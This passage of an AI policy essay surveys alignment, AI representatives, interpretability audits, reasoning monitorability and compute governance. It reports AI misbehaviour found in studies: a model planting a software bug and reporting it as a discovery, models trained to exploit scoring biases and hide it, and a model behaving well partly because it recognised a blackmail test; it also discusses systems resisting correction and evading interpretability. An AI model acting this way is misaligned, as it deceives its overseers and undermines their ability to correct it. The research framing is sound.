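Developers can already train a modest version of this resistance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) added a question to 10,000 partly completed tasks, asking the model to pause and reflect. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's smallest model, to answer in line with principles Anthropic had published. They then tested the model, without asking it to reflect, in 100 role-play scenarios whose instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden deceptive purpose, such as a legal assistant who exaggerates risks so that the firm can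 charge more. Graders scored each reply from 0, for refusing and telling the user about the instruction, to 1, for promoting the hidden purpose. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, almost entirely because the model more often refused and told the user.

So alignment doesn't have to mean obedience to whoever gives the orders. But somebody still chooses the system's principles, and in this case the developer did. A system that refuses improper orders may also refuse proper ones, including an order to shut down, and if its principles are mistaken, people will have a harder time correcting it. The original fear of a misaligned system therefore grows as the system becomes more independent of its operators. A workable compromise might be a system that refuses to help with certain actions but never resists correction. This would deny a would-be dictator some help, but it would not stop one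 who could retrain the system.

### A representative for every person

If aligned systems give power to whoever they serve, one answer is to have them serve everybody. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* applies this idea to the "intelligence curse", the worry that people will lose power once their labour is no longer valuable. Greenblatt argues that the problem would mostly disappear if every person had an AI representative that was aligned to them, was as capable as anyone else's, and arrived before they had lost their influence.

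The representative would invest its owner's savings as skilfully as a bank invests its own money. It would warn shareholders who were losing control of a company and voters who were losing control of a democracy. It would also tell its owner when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards. Greenblatt pairs the idea with mandatory interoperability, a rule that would let outside firms customise the leading models (discussed under access). He presents these ideas as a quick guess written in about an hour and a half, and he worries more about misalignment than about the problem they are meant to solve.

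Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that companies and governments will have representatives too, and better ones. A person who sues a large company today faces a stronger legal team, but might still outsmart it because the team relies on human brains too. Once both sides rely on AI, the company can buy a more capable model and run it for longer. Even if the law forced everyone to use the same model, a company could run thousands of copies that share one plan, while citizens' representatives would have to reconcile millions of different aims. Kulveit would still rather have representatives than not, but he thinks they would help only marginally.

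Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people are represented by weaker AI agents than others. The company gave 69 employees each an AI agent and a $100 budget, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week without consulting them. It ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead.

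Sellers represented by Opus, the stronger model, received $2.68 more on average for the same item than sellers represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. But participants rated the fairness of their deals almost the same, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices or sales.

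This was a pilot study with volunteers from a single AI company, small sums and a friendly market, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller gap in simulated consumer purchases, where buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 percent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. Neither gap amounts to disempowerment, but small disadvantages accumulate. If unequal representation reduced ordinary people's share of society's wealth by 2 percent each year, that share would halve in about 34 years.

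*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. In its simulated supply-chain negotiations, the weakest group of models agreed to deals that lost money for one side 22.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the most capable. Better models may still win better terms, but agents above a certain level seem to stop making ruinous mistakes. That supports guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum service, one of the remedies that *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses. Another is to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability, although this would be hard to apply when the other party is the only employer in town or the tax authority. *The Agentic Web* suggests that an easy solution is unlikely, but it also argues that personal agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms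 now have over their users, so any inequality between agents should be compared with the inequality that already exists.

People may also ignore the advice they get. Even a manager who believes a warning may feel unable to act on it when competing with faster rivals. The usual reply is that people in power have a selfish reason to ask whether a new arrangement will cost them that power, and to listen to the answer. This is plausible for ministers and large shareholders, but it offers little reassurance to people who have no power to protect.

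One objection is that an AI representative needs something to bargain with. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asks what it could do for a manual worker whom robots outclass at everything, since it can't negotiate with resources its owner doesn't have. The commenter also argues that while AI is still weak, institutions with full-time experts will use it better than the public can, and that by the time AI is strong enough for expertise not to matter, the public may already have lost. Training billions of representatives would also require funding and organization, which would let a government insist that they put its laws first, and then rewrite those laws. Another commenter replies that "the powerful" include rival parties, firms and agencies with capable models of their own, which would often block each other's attempts to corrupt the system.

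Much depends on whether better advice for everyone makes collective action easier. Millions of AI representatives might negotiate an agreement that their owners could not have organised, such as a strike that begins only once enough people have joined. But capable negotiators might also find new ways to threaten each other or to commit themselves first, and nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger.

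A representative can help its owner use money, votes or the ability to strike, but it can't replace them once they are gone. Early development therefore matters more for this proposal than for most. Representatives could have a real effect on gradual loss of control if they arrive while most people still work, but after that they could do little more than explain to their owners what had happened.

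### Research on institutions and interacting systems

Kulveit concludes that people would need a state aligned with empowering its citizens, as well as representatives aligned with each citizen. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into what they term *ecosystem alignment*, meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a society where people, institutions and AI systems act on one another. They would draw on systems ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. Their open questions include how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and when a loss of influence becomes hard to reverse.

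The field has barely begun. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, or an attractive picture of success. Kulveit reports that his research group tried to study how AI systems of different strength bargain, but had to cut the work almost to nothing for lack of money and computing power. In 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* still described managing the risks of many interacting agents as an area of ongoing research. That work is mostly about stability and security, so it might not reveal whether people were losing influence in a system that ran smoothly.

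Greenblatt would leave these questions for later, because he thinks they are hard and that aligned representatives could study them then. This may be right for the grand theory, but it is less convincing for experiments that would show whether representatives work at all, since the case for relying on them depends on the results. Such experiments can also be cheap. Participants' budgets in Project Deal totaled $6,900, not counting the cost of running the models, and the study produced some of the only evidence on whether people notice that their representative is losing. Repeating it with a company's agent on one side and a tenant's or patient's on the other would test the proposal much more directly.

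### How a researcher reads a model

All these plans assume that somebody can tell whether a system is aligned. Good behaviour during tests is weak evidence of alignment, so interpretability researchers look at what happens inside the model.

A language model works on text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vector through a series of layers that each change it a little. The model uses the vector from the last layer to compute a score for every token it could write next. The vectors in the middle layers contain its intermediate results, in a form that nobody can read directly.

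A researcher records these vectors while the model processes a text and translates them into something readable. The simplest translator is a *linear probe*, a small detector trained to recognise one chosen concept, such as deception. Probes need little compute, but they can pick up information in the vector that doesn't affect what the model does. Other methods use a second model to describe the vector in full sentences, which are more detailed than a probe's output but may include invented details.

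Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method between these two, which they call the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer *ℓ* they compute

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, t</sub>

Here *h*<sub>ℓ, t</sub> is the vector in layer *ℓ* at token position *t*, and *h*<sub>final, t′</sub> is the vector in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. Averaging over positions and a thousand samples of text captures how a pattern of activity generally affects the model's output, rather than its effect in one particular sentence. Multiplying a recorded vector by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, and then by the matrix the model uses to score words, produces a ranked list of tokens, with the words that this activity tends to make the model output, now or later, at the top.

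The list only suggests what the model is working with. To find out whether the activity affects the output, researchers change it and see what the model says. In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" ranked high on the list. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern and changed nothing else, the model answered "rugby".

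They also split the internal representations of many concepts into the part the lens can read, typically 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. The model's reports of its thoughts seem to draw on the readable part.

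The inference can still go wrong, because a list of words doesn't show how they fit together. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, and the lens listed "fake" and "fraud" while the model was reading them. In another, the lens also listed "fake" when Claude Opus 4.6, having failed to find a software bug, decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The researchers could tell only from the surrounding text that the first model had noticed someone else's deception and the second was planning its own.

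A list with no signs of misbehaviour doesn't prove that the model is behaving well either. The lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name, and nobody can make sense of some of its lists. Much of what a model does also doesn't rely on the part of its activity that the lens reads. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a model can speak fluently and recall simple facts without it. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not rely on it either.

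### Audits of models with planted goals

One of the most useful results on abrupt loss of control comes from a test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. But the lens listed "leverage" and "threat" as the model read the emails, along with "fake" and "fictional", and in 71 percent of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test, the model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

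The model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. This was one of several causes, since the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. Still, an ordinary safety test would have recorded a perfect score and missed the 7 percent.

A method is harder to check on a model whose real goals nobody knows, so researchers train models with planted faults and see whether the method finds them. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two such models.

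The first model, built by MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in coding work. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, and counted words like "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" in the lens's lists at the start of its replies. These words appeared often in the misaligned versions, including the one that had received safety training, and almost never in a normal version. The lens showed no sign of the problem on requests unrelated to programming.

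Marks and colleagues had trained the second model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared in the lens's lists, even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared for a version of the model without the planted goal, and an older reading method found neither word in the misaligned model.

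These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than a real audit. The researchers knew what to look for and could choose their words accordingly. They also had a clean version of each model for comparison, which nobody would have when auditing a company's only flagship model. A goal planted through brief extra training may leave a clearer trace than one that develops over months. *J-Space*, an outside explainer of the method, reproduces a small example on an openly available model, but these audits used Anthropic's models.

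For now, a suspicious reading is a reason to investigate further. Suppose a screening tool flags 90 percent of misaligned models and 5 percent of sound ones, and that one model in a hundred is misaligned. About 15 percent of the models it flags would then be misaligned. A developer who shelved every flagged model would mostly shelve sound ones, and might soon stop using the tool.

Training a model until the readings look clean is also risky, because it could teach the model to pursue a bad intention through activity that the lens doesn't reach, rather than remove the intention. The reflection training described earlier offers some reassurance. In a second test, with 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, it lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ethical concepts that the training had added, the score rose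 back to 0.22, so in this case at least, the new readings reflected something that governed the behaviour. But this training rewarded good reflections and never penalised suspicious readings, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model to produce clean readings.

### Reading the written reasoning

A simpler way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Monitorability* is the degree to which someone can tell from that text what the model is doing and why. Reading the text doesn't require access to the model's internal vectors, and a second AI system can read far more of it than people could. In the blackmail test, readers could tell from the written reasoning alone that the model usually identified the scenario as a test.

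A model's written reasoning is useful only if it includes what drives the model's behaviour, which is not guaranteed. OpenAI has reported that written reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. This makes tools for reading models' internal activity more valuable. It also means that a safety plan based on reading models' reasoning may protect people for only a few generations of models, so funders should consider how long a method will keep working as well as how long it takes to develop.

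### What interpretability offers against a gradual loss

If control is lost gradually, interpretability is most useful for finding out whom a system really serves. A bank that offers customers a free financial representative could train it to favour the bank's own products. The model that slipped chocolate into recipes had a similar fault, a planted preference that it concealed from users, and the lens revealed traces of that preference in answers to unrelated questions. Greenblatt's proposal depends on representatives without secret loyalties, so independent audits of this kind would be nearly a precondition for it.

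An audit for loyalty would not catch an agent that is honest but outmatched. In Project Deal, Haiku did its best, as far as anyone knows, for the people it represented, but they still got worse prices and didn't notice. Ordinary performance tests would reveal this weakness more easily than studying the model's internal activity.

Interpretability cannot show how much a society depends on its AI systems. For example, a tax office's ability to collect taxes without its AI system depends on how many inspectors remain, what they still know and whether anyone is training new ones. Researchers cannot learn these things by examining the model, so interpretability helps much less against a gradual loss of control than against an abrupt one.

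Interpretability research could also backfire if control is lost gradually, for the same reason that obedience could. Gurnee and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin its answers by choosing options it had earlier rejected, such as low food prices over animal welfare. The lens then listed "BUT", a sign of conflict, although in 88 percent of cases the model still argued for the imposed choice. An operator who wanted a more compliant system could look for such signs and suppress whatever produced them. Suppressing ethical concepts undid most of the improvement in honesty in one experiment and part of it in the other, so the technique used to confirm that a model has scruples can also remove them. It therefore matters who can alter a model as well as read it. Outside auditors need to be able to run such experiments on a copy of the model, and a government or company that changes the version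 it uses should have to tell them.

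## Compute governance and slowing AI development

Alignment research may need more time than competing companies will allow. Governments could provide some of that time by controlling the chips that developers need, or at least by tracking where those chips are and how they are used. The same chips run the AI systems that replace workers and officials, so governments could also regulate them to address a gradual loss of control, although most proposals cover only training.

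### Why governments can control chips

AI chips are easier to oversee than trained models, because they have to be made, shipped, housed and powered, while a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that oversight is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, a leading model needs thousands of them, and few firms can make them. Inspectors can count the chips, and a large cluster is hard to hide because it draws so much power. There are also few developers to watch. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model now costs.

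Regulators can measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A thousand chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁴ in a hundred days, which is close to the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. However, the number of operations is only a proxy for danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous system.

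### Instruments for governing training

| Instrument | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs | A legal duty on developers and an office that can read the reports | Early knowledge of who is training what, and how safely |
| Compute threshold | An agreed way to count operations, and regular updates | A line that decides which developers a rule covers |
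| Export controls | Licences, customs checks and help from other countries in the supply chain | Fewer advanced chips in rival countries |
| Location verification | Inspections, or chips that report their position | Evidence of where the chips are |
| Cap on training | All of the above, and a way to tell what chips are doing | A limit on how capable new models can become |

**Reporting** is the least burdensome of these measures. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to report their safety test results and how they protect their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months, but the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The European Union's Code of Practice contains reporting requirements, while state laws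 in California and New York mainly make developers publish their safety policies. US Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would add disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Reporting a training run to officials doesn't stop it, but it helps a little if control over AI is lost abruptly, because officials can't intervene in a run they don't know about. If control is lost gradually, reports that cover only training are worth almost nothing. With very little extra work, officials could use the same form to ask how much computing power a company uses to run its finished models, and for which industries.

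**Export controls** mainly target China. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, Lau and colleagues report, it had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers getting around the controls by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

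Congress may soon go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders cleared three chip bills in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The revised AI Overwatch Act, as Lau and colleagues describe it, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying top-end chips or using them remotely. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The third bill deals with location.

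If control is lost abruptly, export controls help by reducing the number of developers able to build a dangerous system. In the earlier example of ten developers who each run a 10 percent risk of dangerous misalignment, halving their number would lower the chance of at least one failure from about 65 to 41 percent. The controls also lengthen the lead of the remaining developers, who could use it to be more careful or could keep racing. If China responds by rushing its own programme, the benefit could disappear. If control is lost gradually, the controls have almost no effect, because an American insurer replaces its claims staff with AI just as quickly whether or not a Chinese insurer can buy the same chips.

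The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have **location verification** within 180 days of the bill becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or a signal that the chip sends when it connects. The signal is the hardest of the three to evade and probably the cheapest, according to accounts in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The chip industry's association called the requirements potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since said it will make some foreign cloud providers use its tracking technology.

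Nvidia calls the diversion of chips insignificant, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #167*, estimates that smuggled Nvidia chips in China make up about 3 percent of the world's computing power.

A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is being used for, and the bill would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. The bill's direct benefit is therefore small if control is lost abruptly and near zero if it is lost gradually. But every stronger measure depends on knowing where chips are, and each year of delay adds chips that nobody can trace. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so it remains even though new chips soon outnumber old ones. Foster plans to propose operating licences next year, which each advanced chip would have to verify before connecting. That could stop a dangerous training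 run, but it would also give whoever issues the licences power over everyone who uses AI (discussed under access).

Caps on training would do most to prevent a takeover, because they would limit the gain in capability, which is the first step toward an abrupt loss of control. These caps are still only proposals, and one written as a fixed number would not last.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues, drawing on historical estimates by Ho and colleagues, say that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year. If a capability takes *C* operations today and the requirement falls *r*-fold a year, then after *t* years it takes *C* / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today:

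| Years later | Operations needed at 3-fold a year | Operations needed at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

A law that covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations would almost immediately stop covering this capability. After three years, a developer could reach it with less than 4 percent of the threshold or, at the faster rate, less than half a percent.

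The 3-fold figure averages over years that included sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold, or about two years' progress at once. The 6-fold column is based on an assumption of faster progress rather than a measured trend, but not an extreme one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If training efficiency sped up in proportion, two years of progress would fit into one, and the rate would be 9-fold a year.

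Full automation of AI research could bring a much larger change. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* suggests that software progress might then be perhaps ten times faster. Fitting ten years of threefold annual gains into one year would cut the computation needed from 10²⁶ operations to about 1.7 × 10²¹. The presentation also lists things that could prevent this, such as diminishing returns and the computing power that experiments need, so the figure is better read as an outer limit than as a forecast.

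Cost thresholds have the same weakness. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1. Winter and Bullock conclude that legislatures should let an agency set and update the definition, though they admit this gives unelected officials more discretion.

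To keep covering the same capability, the agency would have to halve its threshold about every eight months at the 3-fold rate, and every five at the 6-fold rate. Covering only the few most advanced models would be easier, since the threshold should then rise as their developers use more computing, but a misaligned system can still do harm after a better one appears. A falling threshold would eventually reach university laboratories and then home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Updating a threshold therefore prolongs its usefulness by some years at most, and the value of a cap depends heavily on what people do in those years.

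### Computing power for deployed models

Running a trained model, called *inference*, uses chips just as training does. A gradual loss of control depends mostly on inference, because a model displaces people only when it is used. Governments could measure the computing used for inference, tax it or decide who gets it.

Measurement is the easiest of these, but it currently relies on scattered figures. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian market commentary, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and that only 27 percent of it went on running models for paying customers. A statistics office that collected such figures by industry could see whether ministries, banks or police forces were coming to depend on AI, years before job losses appeared in other data. It could also spot a company that suddenly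 devoted a large share of its chips to having AI systems do AI research, which would matter if control were lost abruptly. Measuring inference would therefore help in either case, though only modestly, since a government still has to act on what it learns.

Taxation is harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on AI revenue, with the proceeds going to people. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks this is worth trying but asks how it would work when nearly all income comes directly or indirectly from AI, and when companies can disguise AI revenue as human work done under AI direction. A tax on computing would avoid that question, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without deciding who did the work. But it would also give companies a reason to move their data centres abroad, so enforcing it would require something like location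 verification.

Even a tax that companies can't avoid might do little to keep people in work. Suppose an office clerk costs $50,000 a year and a model does the same job with $2,000 of computing. With a 100 percent tax on computing, the employer would still save $46,000 by replacing the clerk, and the rate would have to reach 2,400 percent before the two cost the same. Falling prices would weaken the tax's effect further. According to Anthropic, as reported in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, costs about 75 percent less to run than Haiku 4.5. A computing tax could more plausibly fund an income for displaced workers, but that would leave them dependent on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

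A government could do more by allocating computing power. It might reserve some for courts, local councils and citizens' own AI representatives, or limit how much the police and army may use so that they still need people. Officials would have to know what each chip was doing and for whom. That would take far more surveillance than limiting training, because training involves a handful of large projects a year, while inference serves millions of customers every day. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would be more invasive than the controls they propose, which deliberately leave existing models running. The proposals for the tax and the allocation scheme don't specify rates, exemptions or enforcement, so their payoffs are more uncertain than those of any limit on training.

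### The slowdowns of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI so that institutions and alignment research could keep up, according to Scientific American. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks while it made its research environments more secure. It also held back its largest planned run, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

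In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards, and international coordination on the speed of progress. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. Some critics called the companies' informal agreement a cartel, but a White House accord then allowed them to meet and agree on safety standards, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*.

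"Pacing" would restrict AI development less than a pause would. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post about the open letter of that name, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine that the driver can't switch off. The post also includes the remark that almost everyone who signed the letter wants better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027. On that reading, the signatories want to slow the advance of the most capable systems while existing AI continues to spread.

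This is roughly what has happened since. In October Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched new products. In November OpenAI released two more models, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. It also published a measure of its own progress and invited others to publish theirs. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safeguards, and is moving more than a hundred other employees, but its smaller research projects continue.

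WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But the delay is small relative to the speed of progress. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it would still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress in a year that included a complete six-week halt.

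Outsiders also have few ways to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training start. The best evidence of the delay is the company's October stock-market filing, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk.

Amodei's larger proposal is a law that would let regulators or licensed testers block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. If each generation of models would otherwise take six months to produce the next, the longer wait would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months, slowing it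 by a quarter to a third. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model.

Hours later OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reasoning that systems far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. OpenAI would set the limit partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

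Perplexity tracks capability more closely than a count of operations does, so more efficient training would not erode the limit in the same way. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement among developers and doesn't say who would check them, whereas Amodei would put them into law.

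Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz answers in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this reason counts only against a pause that excludes China, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want one that included every country.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a plan for a pause of that kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and doesn't restrict smaller ones. The ban is strict, since some well-known models from 2025 already exceed its limit by a factor of four or five.

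Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The limit is so low because 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed earlier. Intelligence agencies, police and inspectors would find existing chips through sales records, power use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models rather than training new ones. They would have to do this on site until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips.

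The draft's most controversial part also restricts research into more efficient training. Without that restriction, a run small enough to need no approval would match today's banned runs in a little over four years at the 3-fold rate, or about two and a half years at the 6-fold rate. Scher and colleagues dislike limiting research but see no alternative, and they expect verification to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, other means to disrupt the projects of countries that refuse to join.

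The halt could last for decades. The conditions for ending it include a long record of success in alignment research and, if world leaders wish, progress on unemployment and power concentration. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and that governments could abuse its surveillance. They reply that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligent system.

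Scher and colleagues say the political will to sign such an agreement does not exist and propose a staged version, while Winter and Bullock think such a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future. But Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might gain only about six months, and an agreement between the two countries alone perhaps a couple of years.

The design may also be going out of date. It controls training but leaves inference unrestricted, which Scher and colleagues say is enough only until existing models can cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI research. After that, governments would have to control inference as well. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic suggests that this point may be near. If governments then build a system to monitor inference and prevent a takeover, it will also provide most of what they need to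 measure the gradual replacement of people.

### Whether a slowdown is robust

Extra time is useful whether control over AI is lost abruptly or gradually. Alignment researchers can use it to finish their methods, and governments can use it to reform taxes, train officials and decide which jobs people should keep. But a training pause gives governments less time than it seems to, because companies keep selling existing models.

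AI companies might sell their existing models more aggressively during a pause, since they would still have their chips, their engineers and investors who want a return. manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, noted that it would be convenient for Anthropic if its competitors stopped developing new models while its own revenue kept coming in. Világgazdaság makes a similar point approvingly, arguing that slower development would let the company concentrate on earning money from existing models. If Anthropic moved a fifth of the computing it uses for other purposes to serving paying customers, the amount serving them would grow by about half.

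On the other hand, a pause limits the AI capabilities that organisations can adopt. If today's models can do only some of a ministry's work, the ministry will still need officials after automating everything it can. A pause of a few months makes little difference, because most organisations are still far from using existing models fully. A cap on capabilities that lasted for decades would keep people necessary for the work those models can't do, and so preserve much of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

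Whether a slowdown helps or hurts can therefore depend on how long it lasts. Suppose a one-year pause cuts the risk of an abrupt loss of control by 3 percent but raises the risk of a gradual one by 1 percent, because companies push existing models harder. Its break-even probability is 1/4, meaning the pause helps on balance only if the probability of the abrupt scenario is higher than that. A lasting cap that lowered both risks would be robust, but governments might not be able to enforce it without giving themselves too much power. The slowdowns of 2026 are all short.

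Mowshowitz thinks the obvious remedy, slowing deployment as well, is much harder than slowing development. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he asks how people who can't agree to pause building AI could agree to stop using it. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, but every firm, agency and country that competes with another has a reason to use them, and each one that holds back loses ground. He expects that limiting use would take more coordination than the world has ever achieved, and more intrusive rules than a ban on development.

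He is persuasive about rules that govern each use of AI, but governments can also restrict the supplier. He reports in *AI #167* that the White House has vetoed a plan to give more customers access to Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. That single decision delayed the model's spread to many organisations at once. Such a veto works for a single model that officials consider dangerous, but it would be much harder to sustain against ordinary office software, which harms nobody in particular and matters most for a gradual loss of control. For that software, a limit on total inference may be more realistic than a rule for every workplace, though it would face the same pressure from competitors abroad.

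### Whether a pause stores up a later jump

A pause could also make an abrupt loss of control more likely once it ends. If manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods while nobody trains a large model, the first developers to resume could go straight to a much more capable one. They would skip the intermediate models from which people might have learned what goes wrong.

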